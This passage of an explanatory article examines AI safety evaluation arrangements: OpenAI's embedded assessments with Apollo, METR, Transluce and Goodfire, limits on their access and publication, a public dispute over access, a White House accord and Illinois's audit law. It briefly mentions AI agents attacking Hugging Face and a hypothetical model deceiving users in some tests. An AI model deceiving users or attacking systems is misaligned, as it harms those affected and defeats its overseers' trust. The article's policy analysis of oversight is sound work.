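Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed his account of the company. It said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

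The effect on other employees does not depend entirely on who was right. An employee who notices a problem in a training run can see that three safety researchers were dismissed after a dispute about sharing information. If the rules on sharing are unclear, it is safest for them to say nothing to an evaluator. They could lose their job, whereas the FDA only took Mosholder's talk off an agenda.

OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing what employees may tell embedded evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. It could do this without reopening the three cases. This would also protect legitimate secrets better than leaving employees to guess.

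### OpenAI's terms for four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpreting what happens inside them. The table compares Accenture's role at Anthropic with three of the roles at OpenAI.

| Evaluator | Access | Funding | Publication |
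|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Comparable to an employee's | Anthropic pays | Anthropic says there are no reporting standards yet |
| Apollo | Six people for four months, limited to agreed claims, models and periods | Apollo's usual policy is to charge the market rate | Two reports, with possible redactions |
| METR | Material from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with METR setting priorities within it | METR's policy is to take no payment from AI companies | OpenAI says assessors can publish their findings |
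| Transluce | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs | Its own report, with possible redactions and nothing about internal-only models |

Reinforcement learning, in METR's row, is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

The table leaves out Goodfire because its role is different. Its researchers will analyse and debug models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will also publish what it discovers. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may still make the models safer, but a company that helps fix a model is badly placed to judge it independently.

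OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who join the pilot and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Some screening is reasonable for people who will handle valuable secrets. But the company could also use this power to keep out a critic, much as FDA officials could use a broad rule about appearances against an adviser whose opinion they disliked.

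OpenAI selects the employees with whom Apollo may discuss confidential matters, although Apollo can suggest names (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said interviews help evaluators find their blind spots, but complained that none of the four groups could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. OpenAI answered that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

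Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The November terms therefore fall short of what Altman promised in September, even if they give outsiders more than they had before. Altman may still keep his promise in later phases. OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027.

### What the evaluators may publish

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish something it learned from talking to an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

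Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. Without an explanation, readers can mistake a gap for a clean result. If they know that Apollo asked for certain training records and OpenAI refused, they can put less trust in a reassuring conclusion. Transluce will also report what it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined.

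The restriction on internal-only models is harder to make up for. If Transluce finds that an unreleased model deceives its users in eight of 100 tests and a released model does so in one, the public will see only the second figure. Transluce can warn readers about the rule, but it can't tell them that the unpublished result was worse.

The full report will go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also go directly to the committee if it can't settle a dispute over access or redactions with OpenAI's executives. This right is probably the most useful one in the agreement, because the committee oversees the people who decide on releases. An evaluator who can reach the committee directly depends less on executives to pass on bad news about their own decisions.

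Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is sensible when a finding would help criminals attack a system. For other findings, a short, fixed deadline would protect the company from surprises without letting it delay an embarrassing report until after a release.

Good testing conditions don't guarantee that the public learns anything. In summer 2026, AVERI tested a Google model with questions that Google could not see, while Google kept the model secret from AVERI. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and neither published a safety score. The test was meant to try out the method, which seems to have worked fairly well, but the same arrangement could keep a bad result private.

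### Findings without advice on release

None of the four OpenAI projects will assess whether the company should release a particular model. Apollo will report conclusions about subversion, METR will look for misbehaviour in one training run, and Transluce will judge whether OpenAI's own tests are good enough. Goodfire will suggest improvements to researchers, who can accept or reject them. According to thezvi, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

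The agreed scope of METR's Hugging Face investigation was even narrower in one respect, because it excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training and "how it could be addressed". The investigators could describe what had gone wrong, but advising on how to prevent it was outside their assignment. There may have been a good practical reason for this, since they had only six days on OpenAI's premises.

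One reason to leave the release decision to others is that evaluators may know little about the downsides of delay. But the members of OpenAI's internal advisory group work for the executives they advise, so if outside evaluators give only findings, nobody independent tells those executives that they should delay a model. Transluce's planned assessment in 2027 may help a little, because OpenAI intends to share how test results inform its release decisions. Evaluators who know this could at least say when a result should have triggered a delay under OpenAI's own rules.

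### A public argument about access

Evaluators can advocate for the conditions they need without arguing for a conclusion about the model. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI was not giving evaluators the access it had promised. He said the company had interpreted the assessment's whole scope as "part of a model's training", according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Outside experts said this would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems follow their creators' goals.

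Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still negotiating. Chen said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitoring tools and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

Neither man publicly named a request that OpenAI had refused, so it is hard to say who was right about the details. Nightingale's researchers predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) also describes this risk.

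Going public may have been Apollo's best way to press OpenAI for wider access, because OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Complaining about access at the start also damages an evaluator's neutrality less than campaigning for a verdict. Meinke only had to argue that Apollo couldn't tell whether the models were dangerous, not that they were. But OpenAI could choose a less demanding partner next time, and other evaluators will notice how it treats Apollo.

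### The White House accord

On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. The companies agreed to monitor what their AI systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. They also pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

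A company can therefore sign the accord, hire an auditor and ignore the report without breaking the law. The accord might still have some effect, because other signatories, investors and journalists can ask whether a company has kept its word. OpenAI cited the accord as one reason for the November assessments but did not mention Altman's stronger promise of employee-like access. Because of this omission, thezvi suspected the company was retreating from that promise.

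Evaluators told NPR that there are no standards for what their reports must include. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, said the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

### Illinois's audit law

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From January 2028, the law will require companies that develop the most advanced AI and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission an independent compliance audit every year and publish a summary.

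A compliance audit checks whether a company has met its obligations, not whether its next model is safe. A company could follow every step of its safety policy and still release a dangerous model if the policy was too weak. A yearly audit will also often come after a release. If a developer releases a model in February and the auditor reports in December, the report can influence only later models.

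The duties MINT Research describes, to commission the audit and publish the summary, do not require a company to withdraw a model that the auditor criticises. But regulators, customers and directors would find it hard to ignore a published finding that a company broke its own rules. Public officials can also act without waiting for an auditor. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face.

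Other proposals would change who the auditors answer to. The policy nonprofit Fathom proposes that governments license independent verification organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. California's governor has signed two bills on these organisations, one of which creates a register of AI auditors, and a bill in Congress includes a similar scheme. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, thinks government oversight is necessary because auditors who rely on AI companies for income might "start rubber-stamping stuff".

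A licence would make it easier for auditors to deliver bad news, since the government could withdraw it from those who were too lenient, but it wouldn't by itself make a company act on the news. Lawmakers could require companies to answer each serious finding in writing before a release, and to give the board both the finding and the answer. Executives could still overrule an evaluator, but they would have to explain why.
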